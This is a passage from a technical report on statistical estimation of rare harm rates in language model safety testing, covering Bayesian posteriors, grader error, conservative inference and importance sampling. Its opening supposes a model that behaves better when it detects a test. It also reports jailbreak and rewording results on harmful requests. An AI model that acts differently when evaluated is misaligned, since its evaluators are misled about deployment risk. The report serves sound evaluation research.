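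Finally, the atmosphere does not react to being measured, but a language model receives the test as its input, and its output can depend on any feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. If this makes its harm rate lower on tests, collecting more test data only narrows the posterior around the wrong value. With 20 harmful outputs in 100,000 test outputs, the exceedance probability for a threshold of 5 in 10,000 is under 0.001%, even if the same model produces 6 harmful outputs in 10,000 in ordinary use.

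## Estimating harm rates from repeated tests

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. In a controlled test, the developer fixes a set of prompts, runs each one many times and has a grader label every output. This gives a count of harmful outputs for each prompt, and how the analyst combines these counts can greatly change the estimated probability that the model exceeds the harm threshold.

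### One posterior per prompt

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own posterior. Let $\theta_m$ be the probability that an output for prompt $m$ has some property, such as being a refusal. If $r_m$ of $n_m$ outputs have the property, a Beta prior leads to the same kind of posterior as before:

$$\theta_m \mid r_m \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_m + r_m,\; \beta_m + n_m - r_m).$$

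The analyst then chooses a level $\nu$ and computes the probability that $\theta_m$ exceeds $\nu$ for each prompt $m$. These probabilities differ between prompts. If the prompts are independent, the number of prompts with $\theta_m > \nu$ follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which generalises the binomial distribution to unequal probabilities.

For example, suppose an AI agent attempts three questions 20 times each and answers them correctly 20, 18 and 15 times. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probabilities that the three pass rates exceed 0.9 are 96%, 46% and 2%. Adding up the combinations gives a 53% probability that exactly one pass rate exceeds 0.9 and a 44% probability that exactly two do.

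In this example a high rate is good. For harmful outputs the calculation is the same, but each prompt with a rate above the level counts against the model. Kher and colleagues also draw 10,000 random values from each prompt's posterior to compute posteriors for the average rate across all prompts and for the lowest rate of any prompt.

### Single runs and repeated runs

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. When Kher and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, once on 27 of these questions, it answered 17 correctly. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was only 6.

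This gap exists partly because the two numbers measure different things. An agent with a pass rate of 0.6 on a question will probably pass it on a single run but can't answer it reliably. The single run also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, while the repeated runs picked words at random. Comparing average pass rates is fairer and gives a smaller gap, with 63% for the single run and about 54% for the posterior. The single-run figure still lies outside the 95% credible interval.

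The worst prompt often matters more for safety than the average one. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, such as instructions for tampering with voting machines. GPT-4o mini refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But there is a 0.9 probability that it refuses at least one request less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt.

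A model that fails a task once may still be able to do it. ALFWorld tests agents on household tasks in a simulated home. In a single run, an agent failed 4 of 15 tasks, but repeated runs showed that it completes two of those four at least 10 times in 15. There is a 90% probability that it completes even the hardest task on at least 3% of attempts. If the task were breaking into a server, an attacker with a 3% chance per attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

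Kher and colleagues also extend the method to scores with several levels. Applied to a scale of harm severity, the extended method would give the probabilities a developer needs to choose among several actions. When they tested it, 90% credible intervals contained the true value in 98% to 100% of runs, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

### Adaptive sampling

Running every prompt equally often wastes effort on prompts whose status is already clear. Let $\gamma_m$ be the probability that $\theta_m$ is at or below the level $\nu$. The variance of the number of prompts above the level is

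$$\sum_m \gamma_m (1-\gamma_m).$$

A prompt with $\gamma_m$ near 0 or 1 adds almost nothing to this sum. Kher and colleagues therefore estimate how much one more run of each prompt would reduce the variance, run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its posterior and repeat. This took 43% to 44% fewer runs than running the prompts in turn on GAIA and ALFWorld, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where they compared two models' answers.

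On JailbreakBench, there was no saving at a refusal-rate threshold of 0.95. The model refuses nearly all of the requests almost every time, but confirming that a prompt's refusal rate is above 0.95 takes many runs, so nearly every prompt needs many runs. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, a few runs are enough to classify most prompts, and the saving was 54% to 84%. Tests for rare harms resemble the 0.95 case because the threshold and most prompts' harm rates are all close to zero.

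The savings also depend on the reference used to measure error. Kher and colleagues measured how quickly each method approached the estimate from all of their stored outputs. They also tried a simpler reference, the number of prompts whose observed pass rate was above the level. Against this reference, at ten runs per prompt, the error from running prompts in turn was only 11% larger than the adaptive method's on GAIA and 2% larger on ALFWorld. They note that this reference is noisy because it uses only 20 outputs per prompt.

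The posterior for each prompt remains valid when earlier results determine which prompt to run next, while many standard confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. The overall rate has to be an average of the rates for the individual prompts. Dividing all harmful outputs by all outputs would give too much weight to borderline prompts, which adaptive sampling runs more often.

### Partial pooling

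Computing a separate posterior for each prompt works badly when harm is rare. Suppose testers run 100 prompts 20 times each and find no harmful outputs. Under the Jeffreys prior, each prompt still has an 89% probability of a harm rate above the threshold of 5 in 10,000, because 20 clean runs barely change the prior. The most probable number of prompts above the threshold is therefore 89 out of 100. If the analyst assumes that all 100 prompts share one harm rate, the 2,000 clean outputs give a 16% probability that this rate is above the threshold.

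Kher and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on JailbreakBench. With two to five runs per prompt, switching among five priors changed the average error by 60 to 70 prompts out of 100 when estimating how many prompts were above 0.95.

Prompts are rarely either unrelated or identical. Partial pooling lets the data determine how similar they are, so that results for one prompt inform the estimate for another. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It uses hierarchical models, in which the rates for individual prompts or domains come from a shared distribution with unknown parameters. A simple version for domain $j$ is

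$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \mu + \sigma z_j, \qquad z_j \sim \text{Normal}(0,1).$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the rate $p_j$. The parameter $\mu$ describes the typical domain and $\sigma$ describes how much domains differ. If $\sigma$ is zero, all domains have the same rate. If $\sigma$ is very large, each domain's rate has to be estimated from its own data. The analyst gives both parameters priors and estimates them together with the individual rates. The analyst can also add levels, such as prompts within topics and topics within domains.

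Suppose a Beta distribution based on other domains has an average harm rate of 4% and is given the same weight as 50 outputs. Using it is equivalent to adding 2 harmful and 48 harmless outputs to a domain's own results. A domain with no harmful outputs in 50 then has an estimated rate of 2%, or 2 in 100. A domain with none in 500 has an estimated rate of about 0.4%, because its own data count for more. A domain with 5 harmful outputs in 50 has an observed rate of 10% but an estimated rate of 7%.

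That last estimate is an improvement if 5 was an unlucky count, but an error if the domain really is more dangerous than the rest. The prior on $\sigma$ affects how far the estimate moves. For example, Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning, using a prior under which the log-odds of different domains vary by roughly 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The actual results were 47% and 84%. With 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, the prior had little effect, but with 20 items each, it would have removed most of the gap between the two estimates. For harm rates, a developer should choose a prior that allows one domain to be much worse than the others.

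Information from other tests may also help less than expected. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 17.7 million public test responses to set priors for AI systems on new benchmarks. Their predictions were no better on average than with a prior centred on 50% when they gave this information the weight of two observations, and clearly worse when they gave it the weight of 32.

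In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues' overall estimate is midway between the estimates for the two domains. They prefer this to the raw average, which is higher, at about 78%, because there are more reasoning items. Their estimate gives the domains equal weight, but an overall harm rate should weight each domain by its share of actual use.

### Why related prompts make a posterior too narrow

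Luettgau and colleagues warn that "flat" models, which ignore how data are grouped, produce overconfident conclusions. As one illustration, they show that standard errors are narrower than their 95% posterior intervals. This comparison is not very informative, because one standard error either side of the mean covers only about 68% of a normal distribution. For the coding items, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is 44% to 50%, and their posterior interval is 44% to 49%.

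The warning is justified when prompts resemble each other or when testers run each prompt many times. Suppose testers draw 100 prompts at random from a large collection of attempts to obtain harmful advice, and run each 100 times. They find 400 harmful outputs in 10,000, or 4%. The harm threshold for the whole collection is 5%. The exceedance probability depends on how the harmful outputs are spread across the prompts:

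| Relation between outputs for the same prompt | Equivalent number of independent outputs | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 917 | 8% |
| Always the same result | 100 | 34% |

These figures use the Jeffreys prior. The middle column divides the number of outputs by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same prompt. In the bottom row, four prompts always produce harmful outputs and 96 never do. Rerunning them adds no new information about the collection, so the testers have effectively observed 4 harmful results out of 100.

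An analyst who assumed independence would be nearly certain that the model was below the threshold, even if the real probability of exceeding it were one in three. Testing new prompts would help much more than rerunning the same ones. The narrow posterior would be appropriate only if the threshold applied to these 100 prompts alone.

Real test results can resemble the bottom row. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, ten times per task and setting. On most tasks, the models succeeded either every time or not at all. A statistical model that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared Beta distribution, fitted these data better than a binomial model without that variation.

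### Grader error

So far the harmful outputs have been counted as though every label were correct. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the observed rate of flags is

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\theta).$$

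Suppose the true harm rate is 20 per 100,000 outputs, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 100,000 outputs, the grader correctly flags 18 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,980 harmless ones (0.1%). Roughly 85% of its 118 or so flags are therefore false.

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve for the harm rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

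*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI graders. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the grader then flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about the harm rate.

At low harm rates, the corrected harm rate depends heavily on specificity. With 118 flags in 100,000 and a specificity of 99.9%, it is 20 per 100,000. With a specificity of 99.95%, it is 76 per 100,000, which is above a threshold of 50 per 100,000. With 99.88%, it is slightly below zero. Sensitivity matters much less. At 99.9% specificity, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% only lowers the estimate from about 23 to 18 per 100,000.

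Testers usually estimate specificity by running the grader on outputs that people have judged to be harmless. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, they can expect two false flags in 2,000 such outputs, but there is a 13.5% chance of getting none, the same result as a grader that never makes false flags. The estimated harm rate would be about 20 per 100,000 if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and 131 per 100,000 if it is zero.

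A Bayesian analysis treats the harm rate and the false-positive rate as two unknowns and fits them jointly to the flags and the validation results. The exceedance probability then takes into account every plausible false-positive rate. With 118 flags in 100,000 outputs, a sensitivity of 90%, a threshold of 50 per 100,000 and Jeffreys-type priors on both rates, the results are approximately as follows:

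| Evidence about specificity | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Known to be exactly 99.9% | under 1% |
| 2 false flags in 2,000 harmless outputs | 32% |
| 1 false flag in 2,000 | 55% |
| No false flags in 2,000 | 86% |

One or two labels in the validation set can therefore reverse the decision. A much larger set would help, but people would have to check every output in it. With 200,000 harmless outputs, the testers would expect 200 false flags, give or take 14.

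Having people read the 118 flagged outputs takes far less work. If they confirm 18 as harmful, the false flags no longer matter, and the remaining uncertainty is how many harmful outputs the grader missed. A true rate of 50 per 100,000 would mean that the grader caught only 36% of the harmful outputs. The testers can check whether its sensitivity is that low by running it on a few hundred known harmful outputs, provided that these resemble the ones the model produces in the test.

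### Corrections for AI graders in practice

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and several recent papers show how to correct the measured rate for the grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting the graded rate without an interval. It estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from outputs labelled by both people and the AI grader, and its intervals account for sampling error in both this labelled set and the test.

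*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, also corrects its rates for grader error. It measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the test results and the human-labelled examples and recomputing the corrected rate each time. This method is weak when errors are rare, because if the labelled examples contain no false flags, no resample will contain any, and the estimated specificity will be exactly 100% every time.

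*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by using Beta posteriors with a Jeffreys prior for the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. If a grader catches all 24 of 24 harmful examples, the posterior still puts a 5% probability on a sensitivity below about 92%. The paper concludes that 48 labelled examples for each experimental condition are too few for a precise corrected rate. It also considers errors of up to five percentage points in each condition's measured rate. The measured differences between conditions were about 2, 7 and −17 points, and only the −17-point difference would be certain to keep its sign under such errors.

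Even a large validation set can give misleading error rates if its outputs differ from those in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models, since a grader may judge their outputs with different accuracy. Separate rates for each model can still mislead if the model's validation outputs differ from its test outputs, and the paper's own diagnostics would not detect this. For example, a grader might wrongly flag almost no everyday conversations but many legitimate questions about drug doses.

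The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes assessing the grader and the model under test in a single analysis. It notes that AI graders tend to favour outputs from their own model family, longer outputs and certain styles or keywords. The Institute's framework expresses each label as a function of a weighted sum of such factors, and estimates a posterior for the weights. For harm labels, one might use

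$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 A L,$$

where $A$ is 1 for an AI grader and 0 for a human, and $L$ is the length of the output. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the AI grader flags outputs of average length less readily than people do, if $L$ is measured from the average. A nonzero $\beta_3$ means that length affects the AI grader differently from the human graders. The analyst can then estimate what the harm rate would have been if people had graded everything, with the uncertainty about the AI grader's biases included.

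This correction requires some outputs labeled by both people and the AI grader, and it measures the AI grader only relative to people. If human graders overlook the same harm as the AI grader, the analysis will not reveal it. Without a correction, as Kher and colleagues acknowledge, the posterior describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the model alone.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

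Sensitivity and specificity are defined only if each output has a correct label. Additional reviewers can resolve a disagreement that arose because someone misread the output. If reviewers disagree about what counts as harmful, however, more labels will only measure the disagreement more precisely.

Suppose two groups review the same 10,000 outputs, and one considers 2 harmful while the other considers 9 harmful. With a threshold of 5 in 10,000 and the Jeffreys prior, the exceedance probabilities are 7.5% and 95%. Averaging the two counts gives 5.5 harmful outputs and an exceedance probability of 62%, which corresponds to neither group's definition of harm. A majority vote would adopt the larger group's definition.

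*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) estimates risk separately for each group of reviewers and computes a disagreement index, which is the variance of the estimates across groups. It models each reviewer's sensitivity to differences in severity and tendency to rate harshly or leniently, both of which vary around the averages for the reviewer's group. Groups can also differ in the prompts they care about and the model settings they use, so their risks could differ even if they agreed on every label.

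Long tested the framework on an open language model with three simulated groups of reviewers. Average toxicity was low under many settings, but the most toxic outputs became much worse under some of them. The groups disagreed most near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable settings, where a threshold decision is hardest. Long used real ratings of online comments to inform the simulated reviewers, but no real groups took part, and the paper reports few numerical results. The experiment therefore illustrates the method but doesn't establish how much real groups disagree.

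Long also uses "exceedance probability" for the chance that a single output's harm score exceeds a limit. In this report's terms, that chance is a harm rate. Even if the harm rate were known exactly, someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

A developer can do the same with simple counts by reporting a separate exceedance probability for each definition of harm. If these probabilities fall on different sides of the action cut-off, someone has to decide whose definition applies, and it is better to choose openly than to let the rule for combining labels settle it. The choice might reasonably depend on the type of harm. For harassment, the views of the people targeted may deserve more weight than those of the average reviewer.

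### Fixed prompt sets and real use

Even with perfect labels, a fixed prompt set shows only how the model responds to those prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that intervals describe a wider population only if the test items are a representative sample of it. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models make it easier to generalise to deployment, but this also requires a representative sample, because a hierarchical model estimates variation among the tested prompts and can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the test.

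Safety benchmarks deliberately include a larger share of harmful requests than ordinary conversations, which would contain too few to measure how the model handles them. If a model complies with 5% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, its harm rate in deployment would be 50 per 100,000 requests if 1 in 100 requests from real users is of this kind, but 0.5 per 100,000 if the share is 1 in 10,000. The benchmark provides no evidence about which share is right, however many times testers run it.

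The 5% may also differ from the rate in real use because users don't work from a fixed list of prompts. They rephrase requests after a refusal, build up to them over several turns, and share the phrasings that work. To estimate that rate, a developer needs data on what users ask and evidence of how well test results have predicted the rates measured after release.

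## Harms too rare to appear in tests

Tests for the most severe harms often end without a single harmful output. This result does not show that the harm rate is below a strict threshold, because a model above the threshold can also produce no harmful outputs during testing. For example, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in 100,000 independent tests.

### Zero harmful outputs in 100,000 tests

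Take a harm threshold of 1 in 100,000 and a clean test of 100,000 outputs, drawn at random from real use. When there are no harmful outputs, the exceedance probability has a simple approximate form for each of the two common priors:

$$P(\theta > \tau \mid 0, n) \approx e^{-n\tau} \;\text{(uniform)}, \qquad P(\theta > \tau \mid 0, n) \approx \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\sqrt{n\tau}\right) \;\text{(Jeffreys)}.$$

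Here erfc is the complementary error function, which most statistical software includes. With $n\tau = 1$, the exceedance probability is 37% under the uniform prior and 16% under the Jeffreys prior. Reducing it to 5% takes about 300,000 tests with no harmful output under the uniform prior and 192,000 under the Jeffreys prior. One harmful output in 300,000 tests would raise the probability to 20% under the uniform prior and 11% under the Jeffreys prior. The probability depends on $n$ and $\tau$ only through their product, so a threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests.

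The prior has so much influence because passing every test is evidence only against high harm rates. A model with a harm rate of 1 in a million passes all 100,000 tests about 90% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in a billion almost always does. Passing therefore barely changes the odds between these two rates, so the posterior odds stay close to the analyst's prior odds.

Even priors with the same average can lead to very different conclusions from the same tests, and the tests cannot show which prior was right. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider three assessors of a safety system, each with a Beta prior whose mean failure rate is 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 tests without a failure, they put the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 at 20%, 14% and 2%. The 2% comes from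 a Beta(0.1, 1000) prior, which puts most of its weight on far lower rates and a little on much higher ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess software for nuclear reactor protection face the same problem, because such software typically has to pass its final tests without any failures. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor doesn't have to choose a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the worst posterior confidence that any of them gives.

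Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a simple case. The assessor has confidence $c$ that the rate is at or below some goal $g$, which is stricter than the threshold $\tau$, and claims to know nothing else. The worst prior puts all of $c$ exactly at $g$, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the remaining $1-c$ just above $\tau$, because a rate just over the threshold is more likely to produce a clean test than any higher rate. After $n$ clean tests, the worst-case exceedance probability is

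$$\frac{(1-c)(1-\tau)^n}{c\,(1-g)^n + (1-c)(1-\tau)^n}.$$

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, this gives:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Exceedance probability after 100,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 327,000 |
| 70% | 15% | 233,000 |
| 90% | 4% | 83,000 |

The 15% in the middle row is slightly lower than the result under the Jeffreys prior and much lower than the 37% under the uniform prior, so a conservative analysis is not necessarily pessimistic. The uniform prior starts with a 99.999% probability that the model is over the threshold, whereas an assessor who is 70% confident in the goal starts with at most 30%. The method is conservative only relative to the assessor's stated beliefs, so if the 70% is too high, the resulting probability of exceeding the threshold is too low.

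*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that can justify such a belief, including successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of blocks of code, and the quality of the development process. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from learned weights, which nobody can verify block by block, so its developer would probably have to rely on the record of similar models.

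The worst prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad study the probability that software will get through its next $m$ uses without a failure. Suppose a developer is 70% confident before testing that the rate of harm is at most 1 in a million, and then runs 100,000 tests without harm. The probability of no harm in the next million uses is then at least 28%. The prior that gives this minimum puts its remaining 30% on a rate of 0.37 in 100,000, which is below the threshold. A higher rate would cause more harm over a million uses, but the clean tests would also have made it less plausible. Reusing the prior that was worst for the threshold claim would give 31%, slightly too favourable a figure. A developer therefore has to find the worst prior separately for each claim in a safety report.

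### Correlated tests

The formulas above assume that the tests are independent. If the prompts all happen to be easy, or the grader cannot recognise the harm in question, a long clean run is unremarkable. Salako and Zhao allow for this with a second parameter, $\lambda$, which is the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. The probability of $n$ clean tests is then

$$(1-\theta)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{n-1}.$$

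If $\lambda$ equals the harm rate $\theta$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first, so a run of any length has probability $1-\theta$ of showing no harm.

Suppose the assessor with 70% confidence in the goal also allows a 1% probability that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior assigns that 1% to a model just above the threshold whose tests are perfectly correlated. The worst-case exceedance probabilities are now:

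| Clean tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% probability of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 16% |
| 300,000 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 million | under 0.01% | 3.7% |
| 2 million | under 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 5 million | under 0.01% | 68% |

Beyond about 550,000 tests, each additional clean result raises the exceedance probability. Even a model that produces harmful outputs at the goal rate of 1 in a million should produce five in 5 million tests, and it has only a 0.7% chance of producing none. A clean record that long is better explained by a test that cannot reveal the harm. Salako and Zhao prove that the reversal also occurs when the assessor has a full continuous prior for the failure rate. As long as positive correlation has any probability, worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero.

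This result depends on extreme assumptions, such as a model that is never better than its goal. If the assessor could also justify 30% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100 million, the exceedance probability after 5 million tests would fall from 68% to 3.4%. If part of the confidence were in a rate of exactly zero, further clean tests would never lower it. Salako and Zhao accept that a zero rate is possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a self-driving car that relies on machine learning. A zero rate is hard to defend for a language model, which picks its words partly at random.

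After a long series of test prompts with no detected harm, checking the test is more useful than adding prompts. Evaluators can, for example, measure what share of harmful responses the grader detects and compare the test prompts with real requests.

A few failures can also help build confidence in a low failure rate. A failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation between test outcomes, the most damaging explanation for a long run without failures. In Salako and Zhao's example of a self-driving car, confidence that fatal events occur at most once in 100 million miles can eventually approach certainty after some failures, but each failure greatly increases the number of miles needed.

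### Importance sampling

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample from a model that produces the harm more often and then correct for the difference between that model and the deployed one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the harm rate for one prompt at a time.

Testing a single output per prompt can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful outputs. In one study, researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted the requests that led to at least one harmful output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% with one output per request to 74% with 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 18%.

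To avoid drawing 10,000 outputs every time, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that harmful outputs become more common. They draw $k$ outputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered model and estimate the original model's harm rate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of the output under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. In an idealised case, the altered model produces harmful outputs 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the original. About 50 of 500 outputs are then harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a harmful output, so the estimated probability of harm under the original model is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no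 harmful ones.

Plain sampling would need over 500,000 outputs to match the precision of this idealised case. The actual saving was much smaller: Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs are enough for harm rates near 1 in 10,000. They compared their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which would contain one harmful output on average at that rate. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, the exact 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the comparison can confirm little more than the order of magnitude of such a low rate.

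The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every output that the original can, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the original model's harm is of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 10,000 outputs. Then 95% of runs with 500 outputs will contain no harm of that kind and give an estimate of about half the true harm rate. Most of the other runs will give about ten times the true rate. Because most runs would agree closely with each other, a tester who repeated the estimate a few times could easily not notice the error.

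An analyst cannot put the weighted sum into the Beta formula, which requires a count. To calculate an exceedance probability, the analyst would need a separate model of the estimate's error. The tester also needs access to the AI model's weights, which most outside auditors of commercial models do not have.

### How well altered models reproduce rare outputs

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether altered models produce the same rare outputs as the original. "Posterior" here means the distribution of outputs that show a given behaviour, not a distribution over a harm rate. Xun and colleagues took 20 prompts from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 million short replies to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They used simple text-matching rules to label seven behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The benchmark has 21 combinations of prompt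 and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

No method gave accurate estimates with little computation. Adding an instruction or shifting the model's internal activity took little computation, but the results hardly improved beyond about 100,000 model runs. The results from fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving with more computation, but matched those of the first two methods only after about a million runs. Methods that reproduced the real outputs more closely also gave more accurate estimates of the rate.

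On one swearing task, a typical real example was about 80 billion times less likely among the swearing replies of a model given a specially selected instruction than among those of the original model. For a fine-tuned model, the factor was about 22, but building that model took 3.7 million runs. The same number of replies from the original model would have contained about 210 examples, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 7%. A developer who only wants to know the rate can therefore be better off sampling the original model and counting the examples.

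These results don't refute Angell and colleagues, who studied different behaviours and measured errors in the rate directly. Shifting the internal activity worked much better for some behaviours in PosteriorBench than for others, and the type of behaviour explained more of the difference than rarity did. A developer should therefore validate the method on each kind of harm, ideally at a rate high enough for plain sampling to give a reliable comparison. Four more tasks on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters also showed large mismatches for the low-compute methods.

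### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid priors altogether. For an upper limit on a prompt's harm rate they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose coverage is at least the stated level for every true rate. With no harmful outputs among $n$, its upper end is

$$1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n},$$

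where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. For 100,000 clean outputs this gives 3.7 in 100,000, and it takes about 369,000 to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000.

When a test finds no harmful outputs, the lower end of the interval is zero. Nazeri and colleagues replace that zero with a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A language model's possible outputs form a tree, in which each branch adds one token (a word or part of a word) with a known probability. Their algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever the grader labels a partial output as harmful, the algorithm adds that output's probability to a running total. The true harm rate must be at least this total, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

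In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, while the Clopper–Pearson upper bound was 5%. The true rate could be anywhere in that range of five orders of magnitude. A lower bound can prove that the model exceeds the harm threshold for that prompt, but it can't prove that the model stays below it. Proving an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 in the same way would require finding harmless outputs with a combined probability of 99.999%, which is impractical for long replies.

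The guarantee also holds only for the grader's labels. In several of the experiments, an output counted as harmful if it contained any term from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of the terms would also count as harmful.

### From one prompt to many queries

The harm rate for one prompt is a poor estimate of the rate even for the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and some changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst rewording. One query in 19,000 using that rewording would be enough to bring the model's overall harm rate to 1 in 100,000, a rate the original wording would not reach even if it made up all of the model's traffic.

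Developers may therefore want to know how bad the worst of many future queries will be. Let $F(\nu)$ be the share of queries whose individual harm rate is at most $\nu$. If future queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of $n$ exceeds $\nu$ is

$$1 - F(\nu)^n.$$

If 1 query in 1,000 has a harm rate above 1%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 future queries include at least one such query.

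Jones and colleagues had proposed forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They used extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, to extrapolate from a test set to a much larger number of queries. Estimating each query's harm rate by plain sampling would have required too many samples, so as a proxy they used the model's probability of giving a specific harmful reply written in advance. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace that proxy.

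Angell and colleagues tested the formula without extrapolating. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set, estimated $F$ from it, and predicted the worst harm rates among the rest. The predictions were accurate. Because both sets contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, this result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests but not for new kinds of request.

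The estimate of $F$ is uncertain when exceedances are rare. Suppose none of 2,300 evaluation queries has a harm rate above $\nu$. The estimated $F(\nu)$ is then 1, and the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding $\nu$ however many queries follow. If we instead treat the share of queries above $\nu$ as an unknown rate, as we would for any other clean test, the chance that at least one of the next 10,000 queries exceeds $\nu$ is 81% under the uniform prior and 57% under the Jeffreys prior.

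The methods make different assumptions about how the tested inputs relate to real use. For conservative Bayesian inference, Salako and Zhao require each test case to be as likely in testing as in operation. The bounds from Nazeri and colleagues apply to a single prompt, so they need no assumption about the distribution of inputs. PosteriorBench also uses fixed prompts, all short English messages that open a conversation. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling how users write ordinary prompts and estimating harm rates over that distribution, but errors in the user model would add to the sampling error. Recorded traffic is a more direct source, although it may contain few or no examples of the rarest harms.

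Queries are also unlikely to be independent when users are trying to cause harm, because they rephrase requests that the model has refused. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 outputs per request from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful output, but 61% did when they used the worst rewording of each.

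## Forecasts compared with rates in deployed use

A developer who forecasts a harm rate before release can check the forecast's accuracy afterwards by measuring the same harm among real users. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models. Their study shows how much error can remain in a forecast after accounting for sampling error. This remaining error can change an exceedance probability from well under 1% to about 30%.

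### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

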